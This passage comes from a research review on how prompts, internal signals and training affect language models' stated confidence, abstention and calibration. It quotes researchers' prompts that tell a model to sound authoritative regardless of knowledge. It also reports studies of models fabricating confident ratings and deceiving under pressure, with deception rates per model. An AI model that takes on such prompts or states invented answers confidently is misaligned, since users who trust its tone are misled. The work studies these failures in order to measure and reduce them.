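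De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested the effect of demanding an answer from newer models. They used recordings of people reading standard sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water. One sentence, for example, was about a birch canoe sliding on smooth planks. Seven models received transcripts of single sentences and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain. The words had nothing to do with pain, and a simple classifier using only the transcripts did no better than chance, so any rating a model gave was a fabrication.

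Under ordinary prompts, six of the seven models abstained on at least 99% of these transcripts, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91%. De and Pavuluri then told the models that a doctor needed a rating immediately and that abstaining was "not an option in this workflow". How often the models abstained now depended heavily on wording, with one model's rate ranging from 18% to 100% across phrasings of the same demand.

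Most of the models still indicated doubt when they produced a rating, by entering a low number for the confidence figure that the format required. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B fabricated confident ratings in 53% and 76% of cases, respectively, compared with at most 15% for the others. Gemini had looked as reliable as the larger models under ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested it only that way would have missed the problem.

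The doctor's demand covered whether the model should answer but did not specify a tone. The experiment did not test an additional instruction to sound certain, which could remove the remaining sign of doubt in a chatbot that shows no confidence figure.

Some researchers deliberately write prompts that demand false confidence. Persona vectors, a method from Anthropic, uses pairs of opposing system prompts to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice, flattery or hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) reprints the prompts for hallucination. One tells the model that its responses "should sound authoritative regardless of your actual knowledge", and another that "Confidence matters more than correctness." The opposing prompts tell the model to admit what it doesn't know and never to fabricate.

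For each trait, the method runs the model on 20 questions under each of five pairs of prompts, which gives 200 responses. It averages the model's internal activity over the responses to each kind of prompt and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector that researchers can add to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, or subtract to weaken it.

These prompts show that an authoritative tone can closely accompany invention, but they can't show that the tone causes it, because most of them also tell the model outright to invent facts. A developer who writes "be confident" does not give that instruction. Izawa and colleagues did find a difference between hallucination and traits that are mainly about style. When they used the vectors to push two small open models towards humour or passion, the models' scores on a broad exam fell by no more than 0.5%. Hallucination was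 the only trait that lowered scores by more.

### Removing hedges and adding persuasion

Telling a model to stop hedging works very well, at least on easy questions and matters of opinion. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small study by a high-school student, put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version added the words "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." An AI judge scored each response from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (full of hedging).

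On opinion questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the average score fell from 1.59 for the plain question to 0.43 with the demand. On factual questions it fell from 0.07 to exactly 0. Most of the factual questions were like "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", so the models had little reason to hedge even without the demand.

The demand appeared in the user's message, and the study measured style rather than correctness. The study is therefore good evidence that models can change their tone on request, but no evidence about errors. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 said flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading."

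A short label in a prompt may have much less effect than an explicit instruction. In an appendix to *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues began one prompt with "You are a confident GPT" and another with "You are a cautious GPT". Confidence figures, accuracy, calibration error and AUROC hardly differed between the two. The very cautious prompt from Zhou and colleagues, which explicitly asked for low confidence, had a much larger effect.

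*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasive delivery on three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. A neutral system prompt told the model to arrive at an answer, while a persuasive one told it to give the factually correct answer as persuasively as possible. The scenarios pressured models to mislead, for instance through conflicting goals. Another AI model read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the response was deceptive.

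Persuasive delivery barely changed how often the models deceived. Across two benchmarks and three models, the deception rate moved by between −4 and +4 percentage points, and none of the six changes was statistically significant:

| Model | DeceptionBench, neutral | DeceptionBench, persuasive | MASK, neutral | MASK, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 15% | 8% | 9% |
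| GLM-4.7-Flash | 57% | 54% | 22% | 19% |

Asad and colleagues also had the models rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. They call the second rating commitment. On a scale from 0 to 1, persuasive delivery raised Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers by 0.17 on DeceptionBench and 0.11 on MASK. The other two models changed less, by −0.03 to +0.10. On MASK, Qwen's commitment to its other answers also rose by 0.11, as one would expect if the model applied the tone instruction to everything it wrote.

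People seem to respond to commitment in an answer. In a separate test, annotators compared pairs of deceptive responses to the same prompt, without seeing the ratings, and chose the one they would be more likely to follow. They chose the response with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. The responses also differed in other ways, so the test doesn't prove that a firmer tone caused the preference.

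These results resemble the version of the 100-question example in which tone changes only the wording. But they concern deception, and the judge's rules excluded ordinary errors, so a model that sincerely gave the wrong date would not count as deceptive. The persuasive prompt also asked for a correct answer while the neutral one did not, and that request could have hidden some of the harm caused by the persuasive tone.

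### Instructions to be brief

Developers who want a confident tone often want short answers too, and brevity has a clearer effect on errors. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". It tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, using several wordings of each kind of prompt, and three AI judges voted on each answer.

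Many of the questions came from satirical websites or misleading forum posts. One was about which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. In the sample wrong answer, a model said it was Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. To answer well, a model has to say that the story is false, which takes more words than naming a country.

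The brief prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with losses of up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the explanation needed to reject a false claim. If so, the model may have enough information to reject the claim but no room to use it.

According to The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate*, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini did much worse under brief prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro remained largely stable. These models are all old now, but the result fits Moon's more recent finding that asking a trained model to answer in a few words made it stop abstaining.

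Phare also found that when users stated false claims more confidently, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at correcting them, by up to 15%. A developer can't prevent this by choosing a tone for the model, because users write their own messages.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

Prompts can affect accuracy even when a model has learned the relevant fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on known facts in three open models with seven to nine billion weights. They asked each question six times and kept those that the model got right every time. They then asked these questions again with different text at the start of the prompt.

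Some of the new prompts stressed accuracy, for example "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." Others imitated ordinary use. One of these described a knowledgeable assistant, asked for a concise answer, and added "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about." At the other extreme, a prompt full of typos described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test.

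The table shows how often the models got a question wrong after answering it correctly six times. Each range covers the three models.

| Start of the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic requests | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instructions to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Personas, such as a hesitant speaker | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Bob, who only needs to pass | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

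For example, Mistral 7B had previously placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, which is correct, but it answered the Pacific Ocean when a prompt asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

The experiment does not establish that the request for truth caused these mistakes, because the original questions came with three worked examples and the new prompts with only one, and there was no neutral prompt with one example for comparison. Some questions would also have failed on a seventh attempt under any prompt. The comparison between rows is more informative. For the same model and question set, instructions to be truthful produced error rates only 0.25 to 2.65 percentage points lower than the story about Bob.

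### Expert personas

A common way to make a model sound authoritative is to tell it that it is an expert. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested expert and layperson personas on Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3. The models overestimated their performance as experts and underestimated it as laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

Other studies disagree about whether personas affect accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested personas of different lengths on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

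In one example, Mistral 7B had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one gives a lower total. With the persona of a mathematics expert, it miscounted the possible outcomes.

The same personas improved writing, information extraction and other tasks where format and tone matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may make a model better at following instructions but worse at recalling facts. In models trained in step-by-step reasoning, however, almost any persona improved results in reasoning, coding and science, even one from an unrelated field, so the extra text may have mattered more than the claim of expertise.

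Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did especially well with personas that matched each question's specific field, which improved its accuracy on 37% of tasks and significantly harmed it on none. Very specialised personas made Gemma 2 27B less accurate on 22% of tasks and more accurate on half as many.

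The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A 3.6-point fall, like the one with the short persona, might not be statistically significant on a task with a few hundred questions, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues would then count it as no difference. A persona's effect also depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that "You are a world-class expert" is either harmless or harmful.

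Irrelevant details caused larger problems: when Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they had a particular name or favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. A single test of a tone instruction is therefore hard to interpret. Unless researchers try several wordings and an irrelevant sentence of similar length, they may mistake a general sensitivity to extra text for an effect of confidence.

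### How readers respond to tone and length

Changes in tone matter because most users have little else to judge an answer by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw each question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the model's internal probabilities. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

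When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they consistently overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. The researchers picked questions with a wide range of model probabilities, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People might overestimate the models less on easier questions.

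In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation opened with "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure the answer is A" or "I am sure the Answer is A" (UC Irvine, 2025). People trusted the answers more as the wording became more certain. They also trusted longer explanations more than shorter ones, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

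In Phare, many models were less able to reject false claims when their answers were short. But longer explanations can lead readers to trust an answer more than they should, so developers can't solve both problems with an instruction about length alone.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence worked better. Steyvers and colleagues looked at what happened when people saw unsure wording only on answers with a low internal probability and sure wording only on answers with a high one. People's estimates moved closer to the models' real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

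In that experiment, the prompts controlled only the wording. The researchers first measured each answer's token probability or P(True), then used that score to choose how certain the explanation should sound. A fixed instruction to sound confident gives every answer the wording that the researchers used only for the most probable ones.

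## Measurements of what models represent about their own knowledge

A model that confidently states a wrong answer may have no internal sign that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that doesn't affect what it writes. An instruction might help in the second case by making the model use information it already has, but it can't supply the information missing in the first.

Researchers disagree about whether a transformer can represent its own uncertainty. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that it can't, as the section on theory described. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, take the opposite view and call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". A model's answers alone can't settle this, so researchers also measure the activity inside the network.

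### Probes and steering

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some property from these numbers. To build a probe for accuracy, researchers give a model many questions with known answers, record its activity **h** on each one, and note how often it answers correctly. They then look for weights **w** and a constant *b* that make the estimate

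$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

as close as possible to the recorded accuracy *y*. A common method, ridge regression, minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a formula with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred questions perfectly by chance. The probe should therefore be judged by how well it does on new questions.

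A probe can also find information that the model never uses. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't consult them. Steering tests whether a signal affects behaviour. Researchers choose a direction **v**, usually by subtracting one average of the model's activity from another, as with the persona vectors in the previous section. They add a multiple of it while the model runs:

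$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here *α* sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. If the model abstains less when *α* is positive and more when it is negative, then activity along **v** influences abstention. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, so most of these experiments use open models.

### Early evidence of self-knowledge

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. The paper introduced the P(True) test described in the first section. Large models did well on it, and did better when they saw several of their own sampled answers before judging one.

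Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would get a question right, called P(IK) for "I know". The models predicted this well on questions like those used in training. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) also rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document.

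These results show that a model's computation contains some information about whether it will succeed. But P(IK) came from extra training on questions with known answers, so the results don't show that an ordinary model uses this information.

### Familiar names and invented details

Later studies found a more specific signal for whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found directions in the activity of Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished familiar athletes, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. Steering along these directions could make a model decline questions about familiar names, or invent details about unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Directions found in the base model affected refusals in the post-trained one, so post-training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use.

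Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default, but a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't tell when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model invented an answer.

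This can go wrong without interference when a name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers, so it produced a plausible title instead.

The once-seen facts in the section on theory have the same structure. A politician's name may appear in thousands of documents and her birthday in only one. A signal for familiar names would then encourage the model to answer a question about her birthday, which it would probably get wrong.

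### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar looked for a more general signal of accuracy, testing Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, exam questions, trivia and common misconceptions. One of their prompts asked the model only to solve a problem. Another asked only how confident it was that it could solve it, and a joint prompt asked for both.

The researchers measured accuracy on each question by having the model answer it 50 times. Their probe then predicted the share of right answers from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's estimate correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. On test questions the probe reached an R² of 0.55, so it accounted for about 55% of the variation in accuracy between questions.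 A similar probe for stated confidence reached 0.85.

The next step was to check whether the two probes relied on the same activity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The two directions are therefore almost at right angles, so a model could become much more confident in what it states without moving further along the accuracy direction.

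This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each property, and found them about as far apart as random sets. But even directions at right angles can carry related information. North and east are at right angles, for example, yet a region's more northern towns may also tend to be further east.

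To compare confidence with accuracy, the researchers computed a direction for each by subtracting average activity on low-scoring cases from average activity on high-scoring ones. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the two directions were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. With the joint prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so higher confidence went with activity typical of lower accuracy.

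Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with rating it. That explanation is doubtful, because the joint prompt asked for the rating first and they measured the model's activity before it began writing its solution. The prompt's wording might have caused the reversal instead. Behavioural evidence is also mixed. Ding and colleagues found far fewer confident wrong answers on one set of image questions when the model gave its answer and confidence together.

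### Matching stated confidence to the probe

Miao and Ungar then steered the models' stated confidence. To get the steering vector, they added 11 notes to the confidence prompt, most asking for a particular level of confidence, and compared the model's activity when it stated high and low confidence for the same question. The vector therefore reflects how instructions about confidence change the model's activity.

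Steering with such vectors substantially changed the confidence that models stated. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. A vector made from mathematics problems also changed confidence on other subjects, though only weakly for Qwen. Vectors from base models changed the confidence of post-trained ones, so post-training had not erased the direction.

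The final method combined the probe with steering. The probe estimated the model's accuracy on a question, and software then chose the steering strength that should make the model state a matching confidence. The table compares this method on mathematics problems with ordinary stated confidence and with SteerConf, the five-prompt method from Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary | With SteerConf | With probe and steering |
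|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

The error fell by a factor of 3 to 11. But the probe separated easy questions from hard ones, and steering only made the model's words match the probe's estimate. A developer with access to the probe could display that estimate directly. The researchers also averaged 50 steered replies per question, so the single reply a user sees would be less exact.

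The experiment shows that these models contain useful information about accuracy and that their stated confidence usually does not reflect it. It does not show that the models use this information, because the steering changed the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

Kumaran and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models do act on an internal signal without outside help. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options. The experiment had four phases:

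1. The model chose an option and could not abstain. The researchers recorded its rescaled token probability and, in a separate request, its verbal confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
3. The researchers repeated the second phase on 500 questions with Gemma while steering its confidence up or down.
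4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline to answer in the second. When its token probability was 0.8 instead of 0.7, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, wording or topic, or of how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

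GPT-4o was still not very good at choosing which questions to decline. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If its underlying answers stayed much the same, it withheld about 63% of its errors but also about 53% of its right answers. This gives a score of about 0.10 on the *J* measure from the section on abstention, where 0 means that abstentions were unrelated to accuracy.

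In the third phase, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering and on 7.0% to 66.5% with it, depending on the direction and strength. The researchers built the steering vector only from questions that Gemma answered correctly, so that it would reflect confidence rather than accuracy. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between the real options and the abstention option.

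However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best real option and that of abstaining. The vector was therefore partly a direction from abstaining to answering, so its effect on abstention is unsurprising. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls the decision to abstain, but it is less clear that this signal is a general sense of confidence.

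### How closely models follow a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o's earlier confidence and the threshold in the prompt affected its abstention about equally. A prompt can therefore make a model combine a number from the instruction with information about the specific question, which is what a confidence threshold requires. Moon's smaller open models hardly did this.

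The researchers fitted a curve to each model's decisions. For GPT-4o, an answer with confidence *c* had an even chance of being withheld at a threshold of roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

with both figures in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have *T*<sub>50</sub> equal to *c*. But an answer with 80% confidence had an even chance of being withheld at a threshold of only about 46%. At a threshold of 10%, the same formula gives an even chance for answers with about 60% confidence. GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold, because even a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time.

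The table gives this figure for each model. The next column shows how much the threshold must rise to move a model from 20% to 80% abstention on questions of equal confidence, calculated from the fitted curves. The rise would be close to zero for a model that applied the threshold as a sharp cut-off.

| Model | Even chance of withholding an 80%-confident answer | Rise needed for 20% → 80% abstention | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, verbal confidence |
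|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 86 points | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 46 points | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 81 points | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 109 points | 0.68 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek came closest to the ideal of 80% in the first column, but its decisions changed so gradually that the required rise is larger than the whole scale. Raising GPT-4o's threshold by 10 points made the answers it gave only about 1 percentage point more accurate.

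Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activity just before it answered. The activity accounted for 58% of the variation in its rescaled token probability and 39% in its verbal confidence. But a probe for whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the token probabilities. The probes therefore gave little sign that the model had a better accuracy signal than it expressed in words.

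### What stated confidence measures

In the table above, verbal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. In all four models, however, it helped predict when the model would abstain, even after controlling for token probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined this more closely. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence. They later saw their answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". They had no information about this later decision when they gave the rating.

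In the four models that did not write out their reasoning, the rating in words usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The typical difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probability. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern, including on very difficult questions.

An alternative explanation is that the model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some cut-off. The rating would then predict abstention very well even if it contained only information about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

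In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, internal activity just after the answer already indicated whether the model would later withhold it, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. The component of this activity related to the decision to abstain was nearly orthogonal to the component related to correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

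Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. It is a real internal signal that the model's behaviour depends on, but it is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. A model could therefore follow the instruction "answer only if you are confident" and still give many wrong answers.

Cacioli reports that *How do LLMs compute verbal confidence?* (2026), by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, found that models automatically compute a confidence assessment while answering, store it at token positions next to the answer, and retrieve it when asked. Asking for confidence at the end of a reply may therefore mostly retrieve an existing assessment instead of prompting a new check.

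### Circuits that raise stated confidence

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit that makes models overstate their confidence. They studied two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

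The researchers needed a measure of confidence that they could trace back through the network. They used the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, before the software turns these into probabilities. Their measure is the average score *z* for a set *H* of high confidence figures, such as 80 and 90, minus the average for a set *L* of low ones:

$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L} z_c$$

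For each wrong answer, they then replaced the model's answer in the conversation with the correct one and changed nothing else. To find the circuit, they selected cases in which the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one.

Most of the difference came from a small part of each network, mainly in the middle and late layers. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, reproduced most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high figures. Many of the same components were important for trivia, exam questions and search queries, which suggests a general tendency towards high confidence rather than a judgement about each subject.

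Steering ten of these components lowered the calibration error on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on exam questions, where the best settings reduced the error by about a third for Qwen and a little over half for Llama. Lowering confidence across all answers would also produce such gains, so they don't show that the models became better at identifying their mistakes. In control tests, the circuit responded to the answer in the conversation largely regardless of whether it was correct.

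*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model can be overconfident even when a question requires no stored facts. In one of its stories, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The right conclusion is that it *might* be in the blue box. On such stories, Qwen3-4B was overconfident in its wording, its decisions about whether to abstain and its numerical ratings. The text contains everything needed to recognise the uncertainty, so missing knowledge can't explain the overconfidence, but a failure to reason through the story could.

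### From a readable signal to knowledge

A probe that predicts a model's errors learns from an answer key, which the model doesn't have when it answers a user. This is one problem with inferring from such a probe that the model "knows" when it is wrong, as some researchers do. Cacioli gives an extreme example. For Gemma 3 4B on trivia, a signal that counted how many of ten sampled answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.999, but nobody could compute it without already having the answer key.

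Cacioli's probes are more informative because they needed the answer key only for training. On 1,000 new trivia questions, their AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the layer and token, with the best result from a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The same model's stated confidence scored 0.55. This is good evidence of an unused signal in a small model. Kumaran and colleagues found a lower AUROC of 0.59 in a larger Gemma model, using more obscure questions and a probe that read the model's activity before it chose an option.

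A probe may also detect which questions are hard rather than which answers are wrong. Miao and Ungar measured activity before the model began its answer. If the model would get a problem right in 25 of 50 attempts, the best estimate of its chance of success at that point is 50%, whether the next attempt succeeds or fails. Such a probe could help a developer send hard problems to a person, but it couldn't identify which solutions contain mistakes.

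The signal a probe reads may change from one subject to another. In mathematics, a probe could rely on signs of a long calculation, which wouldn't help with questions about birthdays. Miao and Ungar report successful transfer between subjects for the vector for stated confidence, rather than for the probe for accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) and Moon's adjustment of P(True) transferred only in part. A developer whose users ask about any subject would need labelled questions from many fields, and users would still ask some questions unlike any of the labelled ones.

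Errors that a model makes with certainty are even harder to detect. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, training can store it in much the same way as a true one. Every sampled answer may agree, the token probabilities may be high, and the name in the question will be familiar. A probe can detect such an error only if the model's internal activity differs in some other way from its activity for a true fact. Models can also answer incorrectly when they have stored the right answer. Simhi and colleagues found errors on questions that models had repeatedly answered correctly, so even a perfect signal of stored knowledge would miss some mistakes.

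### Why an instruction reaches the signal only in part

These models carry information about their own accuracy, and some of it affects when they abstain, which counts against the claim that they can't represent uncertainty at all. But the information is incomplete, and its quality varies a lot between models and tasks. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.75, which means that in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about a quarter of the time. If a model used only this signal to decide when to abstain, it would still give some wrong answers or withhold some right ones, even if it applied a confidence threshold exactly.

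The model loses more information when it turns the signal into a decision or a statement. Post-training may have created some connection between what a model knows and whether it abstains, as the refusals for unfamiliar names suggest. A system prompt can change how much the model uses existing connections, but it can't create better ones because it doesn't change the weights.

How well a model follows a confidence threshold can depend on wording that seems unimportant. The threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With the same weights and questions, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100% when given any of 13 of these paraphrases. The researchers used the one that led it to abstain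 on every question at that threshold. A developer who had tried only the original prompt would have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a confidence threshold.

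## Training and external checks as alternatives to instructions

Most of the experiments so far kept a model's weights fixed and varied the prompt. They show what an instruction can change, but not why the model was overconfident to begin with. Researchers can investigate this by asking a model the same questions under the same prompt before and after a stage of training, so that only the weights differ.

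### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of this kind. GPT-4 did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, but its calibration got worse, as the section on theory mentioned. Post-training changed the model's confidence without a matching change in what it could answer.

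Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a similar comparison with six open models, using token probabilities on exam questions. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 0.131. Calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B.

Those figures come from plain text prompts. Putting the same questions into the chat format raised calibration error by another 0.027. The format therefore adds some error, but most of the miscalibration comes from the weights.

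Preference training seems to cause much of the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reward a model for giving the true probabilities of the next token, but DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found poor calibration in DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and improved their calibration with further fine-tuning.

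A stage that harms calibration can still help in other ways: preference training mostly improved abstention in AbstentionBench.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a separate model trained on people's judgements to score the main model's replies. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that express more confidence. They made two identical copies of each reply in a benchmark, then added a confidence figure of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher figure above the other, whether the reply was good or bad.

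Leng and colleagues asked models for a numerical confidence rating before and after preference training. The models gave a wide range of ratings before the training and mostly high ones after it.

Ordinary training with a reward model sometimes improved calibration. Leng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The training lowered calibration error in 9 of the 12 cases, at least partly because the model also became more accurate. On school mathematics with reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

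In one variant, the researchers added a system prompt asking for a confidence figure to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, but kept the ordinary reward model, which favoured high figures. On commonsense questions answered without reasoning, Llama's calibration error was 0.222 and its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.173 and 0.58 after training without those requests.

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model to prefer high figures on good replies and low figures on bad ones. The other first scores the reply without its confidence figure, then adjusts that score *r̂*:

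$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(c - 0.5)$$

Here *r̄* is a running average of past scores and *c* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence now raises the reward for an above-average reply and lowers it for a below-average one. On the same commonsense questions, the two remedies reduced calibration error to 0.121 and 0.046. AUROC was 0.56 and 0.58, no better than after ordinary training, so the stated confidence was closer to actual accuracy on average but no more useful for finding mistakes.

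### Rewards that make honest confidence optimal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has an answer key, so it can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from the usual reward *z* of 1 or 0 and subtracted a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

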